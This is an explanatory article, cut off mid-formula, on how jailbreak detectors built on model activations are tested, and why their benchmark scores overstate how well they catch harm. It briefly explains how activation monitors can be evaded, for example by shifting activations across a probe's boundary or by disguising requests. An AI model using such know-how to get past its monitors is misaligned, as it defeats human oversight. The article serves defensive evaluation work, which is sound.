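# Testing representation-based jailbreak defences against obfuscated attacks

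## What are representation-based jailbreak defences, and how are they scored?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. This training can fail, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give content it would normally refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists more than thirty published jailbreak methods in seven families.

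Because refusal training fails, developers add further safeguards. Many of these work on text, such as a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. Representation-based defences instead use the model's internal activations (also called representations or hidden states), which are the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text. Some read the activations to detect harmful requests. Others change how the model forms them, so that harmful answers become hard to produce.

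Both rely on the idea that a model has to work out what a request is before it can answer it, even if an attacker has disguised the wording. A trace of the harmful request might therefore remain in the activations when the text looks innocent. Researchers have to test whether it does, and the result depends a lot on how they run the test.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, a study of how jailbreaks act inside models, write the step at layer l as

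h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the vector for one token, a is the output of the attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most probes use its value after a given layer. A prompt of 200 tokens in a model with 40 layers gives 8,000 of these vectors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests four base models in which each vector holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

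A defender has to choose which vectors to use. Token position matters because a token's vector can draw only on the tokens up to that point. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares two positions. The first is the last token of the user's request, the earliest point at which a vector can represent the whole request. The second is the last token of the chat template (the fixed markers that chat software puts around a user's message), just before the reply starts. The model generates the first word of its reply from the vector at this second position, so that vector should show whether the model will answer or refuse.

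Other designs combine several token positions. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens of a prompt. The simplest design in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, averages over every token, so two harmful sentences in a very long prompt are diluted. Kramár and colleagues therefore also try designs that use the highest-scoring token.

### How a linear probe produces a score

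A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. The most common type is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation vector, which together form the vector w, and one extra number b, the offset. To score an activation h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The sigmoid function σ then turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

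score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the input. For example, using three numbers instead of four thousand, suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69. The probe therefore flags this input at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Training finds values of w and b that push the scores of examples labelled harmful towards 1 and the scores of those labelled benign towards 0. This does not take much data. Tsatsos trains on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe short prompts.

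Geometrically, the activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the probe is a flat boundary through that space. Before the sigmoid, the score is a point's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of w, positive on the harmful side and negative on the benign side. Tsatsos notes that movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. This helps the defence, because a disguise can change the activations a great deal without affecting the score, as long as the change does not run along w. But an attacker who knows w needs to move the activations in only one direction.

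Probes add very little computation because they use activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

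### Monitoring activations, altering them, or reading the text

A probe produces a score without changing the model, and another part of the system uses that score to decide whether to block the request, end the reply, or pass the exchange on for a closer check. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls this detection and contrasts it with mitigation, which steers a model towards a refusal or a safe answer after it has accepted the prompt.

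Other defences alter activations. The best-known example is the circuit breaker (Zou, Phan and colleagues, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024), which retrains a model so that the activations behind harmful answers no longer lead to such answers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a method that works without retraining, by bypassing the layers most susceptible to a jailbreak while the model is running. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 22 still succeeded when the method bypassed those layers' whole output, and 39 succeeded when it bypassed only their attention component.

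A guard model, such as Meta's widely used Llama Guard, is a separate language model that classifies prompts or responses from their text, usually against a list of hazards. If a small guard model cannot decode an encoded request that the larger model it protects can, the request may get through. A probe does not have this particular problem because it uses the larger model's own processing.

This advantage is limited, though. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are a fixed function of the input, so they add no information about whether it is harmful once the whole input is known. A good enough text classifier could in principle do everything a probe does. The practical benefit of a probe is that it gets the same information with less compute or effort, and testers can establish this only by comparing probes with text classifiers on the same data.

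Surveys may split these defences across several categories. Xu and colleagues, for example, sort defences by the stage at which they act, so they class a detector that uses hidden states as an input filter and circuit breakers as a fine-tuning method.

### Jailbreaks, obfuscated prompts and two senses of obfuscation

In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, a jailbreak starts with a harmful request P that the model normally refuses. The attacker applies a transformation T and sends the model T(P), and the model gives a response R. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, given both P and R, decides that R fulfils P. The judge uses P rather than T(P) because the transformation can change the wording enough to obscure the original intent.

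In an obfuscated prompt, T conceals the request by encoding, rewording, splitting or framing it. Other jailbreaks leave the harmful request in plain view and add material around it, so a filter that looks for harmful wording has something to detect. The same filter may find nothing in an obfuscated prompt.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as the product of a goal, meaning what the user wants, and a framing, meaning how the prompt presents it. The paper's concealed jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and vary the framing until the model complies. The resulting prompts are fluent and plausible, with no odd characters or fixed pattern for a filter to match.

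"Obfuscation" has two senses in this literature. In the first, the text conceals the request from a reader. In the second, the activations look harmless to the monitor. Here the attacker searches for an input whose activations fall on the benign side of the probe's boundary while the model still gives the harmful answer. The text of such an input could be plain. Mishra and colleagues test reworded and reframed prompts, and explicitly exclude activations optimised to evade monitors.

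In practice the senses overlap somewhat. He and colleagues applied seven jailbreak methods to five models and found that the jailbreak prompts shifted the activations towards the region where safe prompts lie. The methods aim to get an answer rather than to fool a probe, so the shift was a by-product. The senses still differ in what the attacker has to know. Anyone can reword a prompt, but deliberately making activations look harmless requires some access to the monitor, or at least a way to find out when it flags something. A good result on reworded prompts therefore does not carry over to attacks on the monitor itself.

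### How to score a detector

Two rates measure how well a detector separates harmful inputs from benign ones. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the share it misses is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Both recall and the false positive rate depend on the threshold for flagging an input. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, and a detector that flags everything has 100% recall and a 100% false positive rate.

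For this reason, a recall figure is not very informative on its own, and comparing two detectors at their default thresholds can be misleading. Mishra and colleagues compare detectors at the same false positive rate. They treat the model's own refusals as a detector, count how many benign prompts the model refuses, and set the monitor's threshold so that it flags the same number of benign prompts. At that rate, the monitor that used the last position before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

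AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful input a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of the harmful input and S⁻ that of the benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every harmful input scores above every benign one. Papers report AUROC very often, since it makes detectors easy to rank.

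A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect most attacks at the threshold used in deployment. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and benign inputs, and most of those pairs don't involve the few high-scoring benign inputs that cause false alarms. Gao reports that, on a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected 64.2% of positive cases when its threshold was set in advance for a 5% false positive rate. In another experiment, on agents that had received malicious instructions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. Gao considers the second test too small to support a firm conclusion, but it does show how much AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed threshold can differ.

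*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) makes the same argument more generally and cites a precedent from privacy research, where some attacks looked strong when judged by average accuracy but failed to identify anyone at realistic thresholds. The better measure is recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, which is the share of harmful inputs the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% or 0.1% of benign inputs.

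This measure needs more benign data than people might expect. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false positives at or below 5%. Gao gives the minimum number of independent benign examples as

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the permitted false positive rate and δ the permitted chance of being wrong. With both at 0.05 the answer is 59. With α at 0.001 the same formula gives about 3,000. A benchmark the size of XSTest, with 250 safe prompts, cannot support a claim about a 0.1% false positive rate. The formula also assumes that the benign examples come from the same distribution as the traffic the detector will later meet. In Gao's agent experiment they apparently did not match well enough, as thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

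### How to score an altered model

These measures do not apply to a model with altered activations, because it raises no flag and has no threshold to set. It only produces an answer, so the tester has to run the attack and have a grader (a person or another model) decide whether the answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer despite the defence.

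The same answers can give a different attack success rate under a stricter or looser grading rule. Cunningham and colleagues have language models write a list of criteria for each dangerous question and count how many of them an answer meets. They count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many as the answer of a model without safeguards. Xu and colleagues propose measuring the grader's effect as the gap between the success rates that automated and human graders find on the same attacks.

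A low attack success rate also needs evidence that the model is still useful. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that gives a safe but empty answer to every question would look very robust. Testers therefore check for over-refusal, meaning refused or blocked benign requests, and for worse performance on ordinary tasks. These checks serve the same purpose as the false positive rate for a detector.

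Recall can't be converted directly into an attack success rate. If a detector has 90% recall, the attack success rate may be below 10%, because the model may still refuse a prompt that the detector misses, or the disguise may confuse the model so much that its answer is useless. Cunningham and colleagues measured this second effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without obfuscation, but only 32.3% and 49% under two obfuscating attacks.

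Researchers can measure an attack success rate for a detector by testing it together with the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues do this, and count an attack as stopped if their classifier flags it at any point during the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate, presumably because the flag can come after the harmful part of the answer.

### Why small false positive rates matter

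Real users rarely make harmful requests, but harmful requests often make up half of a test set. A flagged request is therefore less likely to be harmful in real use than in testing, and an invented example shows by how much.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. If its detector has a recall of 90%, it flags 90 of the harmful exchanges. The number of false flags among the 999,900 benign exchanges depends on the false positive rate. Precision is the share of all flags that are correct.

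| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |

At a 1% false positive rate, more than 99 in 100 flags are wrong. Cutting that rate to 0.1% raises precision to 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve flags are still wrong. Both rows have 90% recall, and they could also have the same AUROC.

The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use, is

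precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of inputs that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Their own detectors look for hijacked AI agents in records of tool use and do not read activations, but the arithmetic is the same. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of the sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every correct one.

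Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A thousand mistakes per million exchanges may be too many if each one blocks a user. For comparison, Anthropic reports that one of its systems refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 per million. Many more false positives are acceptable if a flag only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier.

A detector that scores every turn of a conversation has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks if the errors are independent. Errors within one conversation are probably not independent, and without that assumption the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Interpreting a false positive rate therefore requires knowing whether it applies to a token, a message or a whole conversation.

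### What a test has to fix

All of these scores depend on the test conditions, and they can't be interpreted until the tester has specified the harmful data, the benign data and what the attacker knows.

Recall measures different things depending on whether the harmful test prompts are plainly worded or obfuscated, and whether the obfuscated ones come from families that were in the training data. Kramár and colleagues train their probes on short attacks and some attacks spread over several turns. They keep existing jailbreaks, attacks in very long prompts and automatically generated attacks for the test. Recall on those held-back sets shows how well the probes handle distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the probes are later applied to.

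Benign data need just as much care, because they determine the false positive rate. Ordinary requests for recipes or holiday plans are easy to tell apart from requests for weapons, but it is harder to distinguish hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble harmful or obfuscated ones. Tsatsos found that probes trained on XSTest flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only the proportion of hard negatives moved one detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, with the share of attacks held constant.

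An evaluation also has to specify what the attacker can do and what they know. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read responses, from white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute how each change to a prompt affects its activations. If the defence is a monitor, the evaluation should also state whether the attacker knows that it exists, can tell when it raises a flag, or has a copy of it. Testing with a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks made without regard to the defence under test, assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the defence and never tries again. An adaptive attack is developed against the particular defence. Adaptive tests are still uncommon in at least one neighbouring field. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that only one included attackers who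 adapted.

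## Do high scores on clean benchmarks show that a detector recognises harm?

Clean benchmarks mix plainly worded harmful requests with ordinary benign ones, and probes usually score very well on them, often with accuracy above 98%. But the harmful and benign requests differ in many ways other than harmfulness, and a probe can reach the same score by using any of these differences. A high score therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the model's own representation of harm, or that it will recognise harmful requests of kinds that were not in its training data.

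A classifier can learn a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has no necessary connection with what the label means, which researchers call shortcut learning. If every harmful prompt in a training set is a question and every benign one is a command, a probe that detects questions will score 100% on that set but miss harmful commands. An ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem because its prompts usually come from the same collections as the training prompts and share the same pattern.

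### What clean benchmarks contain

Three collections of harmful requests recur in this literature. AdvBench has 520 instructions, and JailbreakBench has 100 requests spread over ten categories of harm. The version of HarmBench used in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) has 400 requests, including 100 about copyright and 25 about harassment or bullying. According to Thapliyal, most requests in JailbreakBench and AdvBench use direct verbs such as "make" and "create", while HarmBench's copyright requests do not.

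Most requests in these benchmarks are explicit about what the user wants. Jailbreak testers apply an attack to each one, but many detector papers also report scores on the unmodified requests.

The benign prompts normally come from different datasets than the harmful ones. Common choices are Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions, and SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, which contain factual questions. Nobody wrote these prompts as counterparts to the harmful requests, so the two sets can differ in topic, vocabulary and sentence form as well as harmfulness. Since every AdvBench prompt is harmful and every Dolly prompt is benign, a classifier that can tell which dataset a prompt came from can label it correctly without assessing the request.

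### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how a probe's score changes when the dataset changes. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. For each prompt, they took the last token's activation at the last layer. They trained a support vector machine on these activations. This type of classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class.

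They first combined one harmful dataset with one benign dataset, trained probes on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the other 20%. Accuracy exceeded 98% for every combination, in line with earlier papers. They then trained probes on Alpaca and a harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench.

All the examples in each of these test sets have the same label, so accuracy on HarmBench or AdvBench is recall, and accuracy on Dolly is one minus the false positive rate. The table restates some of the results in those terms.

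| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, same datasets | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, AdvBench | False positive rate, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
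| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

One Gemma-3-27B probe that had reached 99.4% accuracy flagged none of HarmBench's harmful requests. Across all seven models, recall never exceeded 30.5% on HarmBench or 43.4% on AdvBench. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests.

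The probes on the larger Gemma and Llama models had lower recall than those on the smaller ones in every comparison. The choice of layer did not make much difference. On three models, recall on AdvBench was between 23.3% and 32.5% with activations from the first layer, and between 31.7% and 46.0% with those from the middle or last layer.

Safety training also had little effect on the probes. Wang and colleagues compared three base models, which are not trained to follow instructions or refuse, with their instruction-tuned versions. They describe the tuned versions as marginally better on unfamiliar data, but their figures show this only for Gemma (34.2% against 33.1%). For Llama and Qwen, the base model was slightly better.

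### How far word counts alone can go

If a clean benchmark tests understanding of harm, a method with no understanding should do badly on it. Wang and colleagues tried Naive Bayes, an old technique that uses no language model. It counts how often each word or short run of words appears in each class and multiplies the resulting probabilities. On the same pairs of datasets, with training and test prompts from the same sources, its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and above 95% for most pairs.

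Probes on the first layer's activations, where the model has done very little processing, gave a similar result. They were 94.2% to 97.9% accurate when the test data came from the same datasets as the training data.

A newer paper by Thapliyal gives a stronger example in a simple baseline, included for comparison with a different kind of detector. A language model starts processing a prompt by looking up a fixed vector for each token in a table. Thapliyal took these vectors from Mamba-130M, a very small model with no safety training, averaged them over the prompt, and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on the averages, without running the rest of the model. This baseline had an AUROC of 1.0 on JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench.

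An average of fixed vectors doesn't depend on token order, so the classifier only had information about which tokens a prompt contained and in what proportions. Thapliyal concludes that harmful intent is already linearly separable in the embeddings. A more cautious reading is that the harmful and benign prompts in this test use different vocabulary. Either way, the test is saturated, with a maximum score of 1.0, so it can't show whether a probe on a modern model's deeper layers adds anything.

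The task was also easier because the training data included the JailbreakBench requests themselves, although a cross-validated version that kept training and test prompts apart still reached 0.998. There were at most 100 benign prompts, too few to measure false positive rates well below 1%.

The two comparisons show that a benchmark score can't be used to determine whether a probe relies on meaning or, like Naive Bayes, on vocabulary, since either could produce the same accuracy. Finding out requires testing the probe on altered prompts.

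### Removing the harm while keeping the form

Wang and colleagues did this with "cleaned" prompts. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For instance, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a benign dataset, then tested the probes on the cleaned versions.

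The paper's "accuracy" on these cleaned prompts is easy to misread. It ranges from 8.0% to 37.0%, yet the caption of the results table describes it as high. If the cleaned prompts kept their harmful label, an accuracy of 24.4% would mean that the probe flagged only 24.4% of them, which would be a good result because they are no longer harmful.

Later in the paper, Wang and colleagues treat a rise in accuracy as the probe correctly identifying benign content, so accuracy here is the share of cleaned prompts that the probe classified as benign. An accuracy of 24.4% therefore means that the probe wrongly flagged 75.6% of them. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two benign ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts.

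They next asked GPT-4o to change the phrasing and sentence structure of the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The share of cleaned AdvBench prompts that the probes wrongly flagged fell from 75.6% to 17.3% on Gemma-3-4B and from 73.6% to 0.2% on Qwen2.5-14B. Since the content was harmless before and after the rewording, the phrasing must account for the drop.

On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also had 99.0% accuracy on the original data but classified only about 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts correctly.

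Alarming words can also trigger a detector when the request is harmless. Wang and colleagues ran their probes on the safe half of XSTest, whose prompts use such words innocently, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. Tsatsos's probes made the same kind of mistake even after training on XSTest.

Together these experiments are good evidence that the probes depended heavily on form and vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they did not respond to harm at all. Wang and colleagues reworded only the harmless versions, not the original harmful prompts. If the probes had stopped flagging reworded harmful prompts too, form would explain nearly all of the results. If they had continued to flag them, the probes must also have picked up something about content.

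The cleaned prompts are also rather strange. GPT-4o had instructions to replace harmful words with harmless ones that sounded or looked similar, and one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A probe might reasonably give a near-copy of a dangerous request an intermediate score. The paper reports only the final classification, so the original requests may still have scored higher than their cleaned versions.

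### Wrong direction or wrong threshold

The results on HarmBench and AdvBench have the same limitation. A linear probe can fail on new data in two ways. Its direction may be wrong, so that harmful prompts no longer score higher than benign ones. Or the direction may still be useful, but all the scores have shifted and the harmful prompts fall on the wrong side of the old threshold. The defender needs a new probe in the first case, but in the second needs only some benign data from the new setting to reset the threshold.

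Thapliyal's main detector, a small recurrent network that runs on the same Mamba embeddings, had the wrong default threshold. It flagged 55.7% of hard negatives, such as benign questions about security and chemistry. A higher threshold cut this to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of harmful prompts. Thapliyal seems to have chosen the new threshold on the test prompts, which inflates the result, but the scores evidently separated harmful prompts from hard negatives well.

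Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results can't fully separate the two explanations. They do allow a rough bound. Let R be recall on HarmBench and F the false positive rate on Dolly, both at the same threshold. Every harmful prompt below the threshold scores lower than every benign prompt above it. Those pairs make up a share F(1 − R) of all pairs, and they are all in the wrong order. By the same reasoning, a share R(1 − F) is in the right order. So

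R(1 − F) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − F(1 − R)

The Gemma-3-27B probe has a recall of 0.0% and a false positive rate of 10.2%, so its AUROC must lie between 0 and 0.898. For the Llama-3.1-8B probe in the third row of the table, the range is about 0.25 to 0.90. Either probe could therefore rank harmful inputs mostly below harmless ones, or do a moderately good job of ranking them above.

The upper limits do rule out a badly placed threshold as the only problem when comparing HarmBench with Dolly. To catch any HarmBench prompt, the Gemma probe would need a threshold that flags more than 10.2% of Dolly. This bound doesn't apply to other benign data. Nearly all of Alpaca also fell below the threshold, and HarmBench may have scored well above Alpaca. Reporting AUROC, or recall at a fixed false positive rate, for each pair of harmful and benign test sets would have answered the question.

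### Training on one source per label

Each of these probes was trained on one benign source and one harmful source, so it could separate them by any difference, whether or not that difference was related to harm. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains mostly instructions. A probe that relied partly on this difference would classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as benign. That would explain the near-zero recall, though Wang and colleagues did not test this directly.

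They conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Their experiments do not support so broad a claim, because they never trained a probe on several sources for each label. The experiments show what happens when a defender trains a probe on two datasets that differ in many ways at once.

The models themselves could recognise the requests that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models correctly identified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the benign prompts in Alpaca and Dolly. Relevant information was therefore available inside these models, at least when they were asked for it. Wang and colleagues did not report the same test on the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where the probes raised false alarms, so it isn't clear whether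 the models would have avoided the same mistakes.

Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about probes. They trained theirs on Mistral-7B's activations using WildJailbreak, a dataset of safe and unsafe instructions, about half of which use jailbreak scenarios. A small neural network with one hidden layer, applied to the final activation of the prompt's last token, caught 87% of unsafe prompts in the WildJailbreak test set and correctly passed 99% of the questions in MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama Guard passed the same share of exam questions but caught only 56% of the unsafe prompts.

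Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that Mistral was better at recognising unsafe prompts than at responding to them safely. When instructed to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, it caught 84% of the unsafe ones, but when given the prompts normally, it produced unsafe answers to about half. Placing the same classification instruction before the prompt only raised the probe's results from 87% to 88%, so they concluded that the last token already contains enough information.

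This is a better training set than a single pair of unrelated sources, because WildJailbreak contains both harmful and safe prompts. But a probe that had learned to recognise jailbreak style could still do well on the test, because the harmful test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts and the benign ones were exam questions that look nothing like jailbreaks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues give no false positive rate for WildJailbreak's own safe prompts.

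Chrabąszcz and colleagues' more complex detector, a two-layer transformer that used the activations of every token, shows a sign of this problem. It caught 95% of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 15% of the exam questions. They attribute this to overfitting on WildJailbreak.

The two papers are compatible. Wang and colleagues also found excellent performance on familiar data, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues had no unfamiliar harmful data that could have revealed a collapse in performance.

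### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

Testing whether more varied training data solves the problem requires many datasets and a way to keep each one unseen. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents.

Besides jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, the collection includes prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an email, document or tool output for an AI agent to read) and attempts to extract a hidden password. Averages over the whole collection therefore describe how well a detector catches attacks in general, and results on individual datasets are more informative about jailbreaks.

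The usual way to evaluate a probe on such a collection is five-fold cross-validation. The tester mixes all the data, splits it into five parts, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test set. The probe that scores a prompt has not trained on that prompt, but it has trained on thousands of others from the same datasets.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation splits the data by dataset instead. The tester trains the detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats the process for each dataset. Fomin merged two closely related password datasets for this purpose, so each probe trained on 16 datasets and was tested on the seventeenth. The method is established in machine learning as leave-one-domain-out, and Fomin's contribution is to apply it to detectors of malicious prompts.

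The results for logistic regression probes on four models were as follows.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded values for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The four probes scored almost the same under cross-validation but very differently under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

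Six of the datasets come with an official test split, but high scores on those splits didn't show that the probe would work on prompts from new sources. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on them, slightly higher than in cross-validation, because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. On one dataset of jailbreaks and instruction hijacking, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test split but 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. That gap of 25.4 points was the largest among the six datasets, and the smallest was 1.2 points.

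Fomin also checked whether datasets with a single label caused the whole effect. Of the 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed, though one of the mixed sets was 95% malicious. On the other five mixed sets, the average accuracy gap was still 12.5 points, so having both labels in a dataset doesn't by itself make a probe generalise.

### What more varied training data changed

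Fomin's study and Wang and colleagues' study both use Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can be roughly compared. Detectors trained on one benign and one harmful source had a recall of 7.5% or 29.0% on HarmBench, depending on the harmful source. With 16 training datasets, recall was 42.8%. Recall on AdvBench rose from 15.2% or 41.7% to 90.8%, and the false positive rate on Dolly fell from 5.8% or 14.0% to 0.4%.

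The two studies use different classifiers, token positions and, apparently, versions of HarmBench, so not all of the improvement comes from the training data. Fomin also found that about 10.5% of the audited prompts were exact duplicates across the benign datasets, which may have inflated the result on Dolly. Still, the improvement is large enough to suggest that much of the collapse Wang and colleagues observed came from training on only two sources.

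Variety helped most when the training data included something close to the test set. AdvBench and HarmBench lie near each other in the model's activations, and when Fomin left out one, the other stayed in the training data. Leaving out both lowered average recall on the pair from 71.1% to 44.6%. For the jailbreak datasets, leaving out the whole category made little difference (70.8% against 69.8%). Thapliyal's detectors also did better on requests worded like their training data. The word-based classifier transferred almost perfectly from JailbreakBench to AdvBench, whose requests have similar wording. The recurrent detector missed a larger share of requests in HarmBench's copyright and harassment categories, whose wording is less like the training data, than in its other categories.

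Even with 16 training datasets, a miss rate of 57% on HarmBench is poor. This is partly due to token position. Fomin's main results use the last token of the user's message. At the last position before the model's reply, recall on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65.0%, but recall on a dataset of malicious emails fell from 71.4% to 29.1%. No layer or position that Fomin tried was best on every dataset, and a defender can't choose the best one for an attack that hasn't appeared yet.

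Llama Guard, the text-based alternative, did better than Fomin's probe on plain requests. It caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. The probe caught 64.7% when its threshold was raised to give a similar false positive rate of 3.7%. On jailbreaks, the probe caught 59.5% and Llama Guard caught 28.9%. The comparison on plain requests somewhat favours Llama Guard, since its training targets the kind of conversational harm these two benchmarks contain. Still, the reversal means that a detector's rank on AdvBench or HarmBench is a poor guide to its rank on disguised requests.

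The distinction between direction and threshold also matters for Fomin's results. AUROC needs both harmful and benign prompts, but most of the datasets have few or no prompts of one kind, so Fomin pools the scores from all 17 tests. Each test uses a different probe, and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale. Even if each probe orders its own data well, a harmful prompt scored by one probe can score lower than a benign prompt scored by another. Some of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may come from this mismatch.

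Pooling scores across datasets probably doesn't account for the whole drop from the cross-validation figures. In a related experiment, Fomin calculated AUROC separately within each mixed dataset and found an average of 0.867, against 0.838 for the pooled scores of a similar probe. Both are far below the cross-validation figures, although they cover different datasets and use slightly different settings.

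### How to find features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for the shortcuts directly. The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning, so he used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses each vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with an average of 47 active per token. Researchers can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

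Fomin then trained a linear probe on these features. If a feature reflects harm in general, its weight in the probe should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from the training data. If the weight depends on one dataset, it should shrink when that dataset is gone. Fomin measures this with a retention score for each feature j:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

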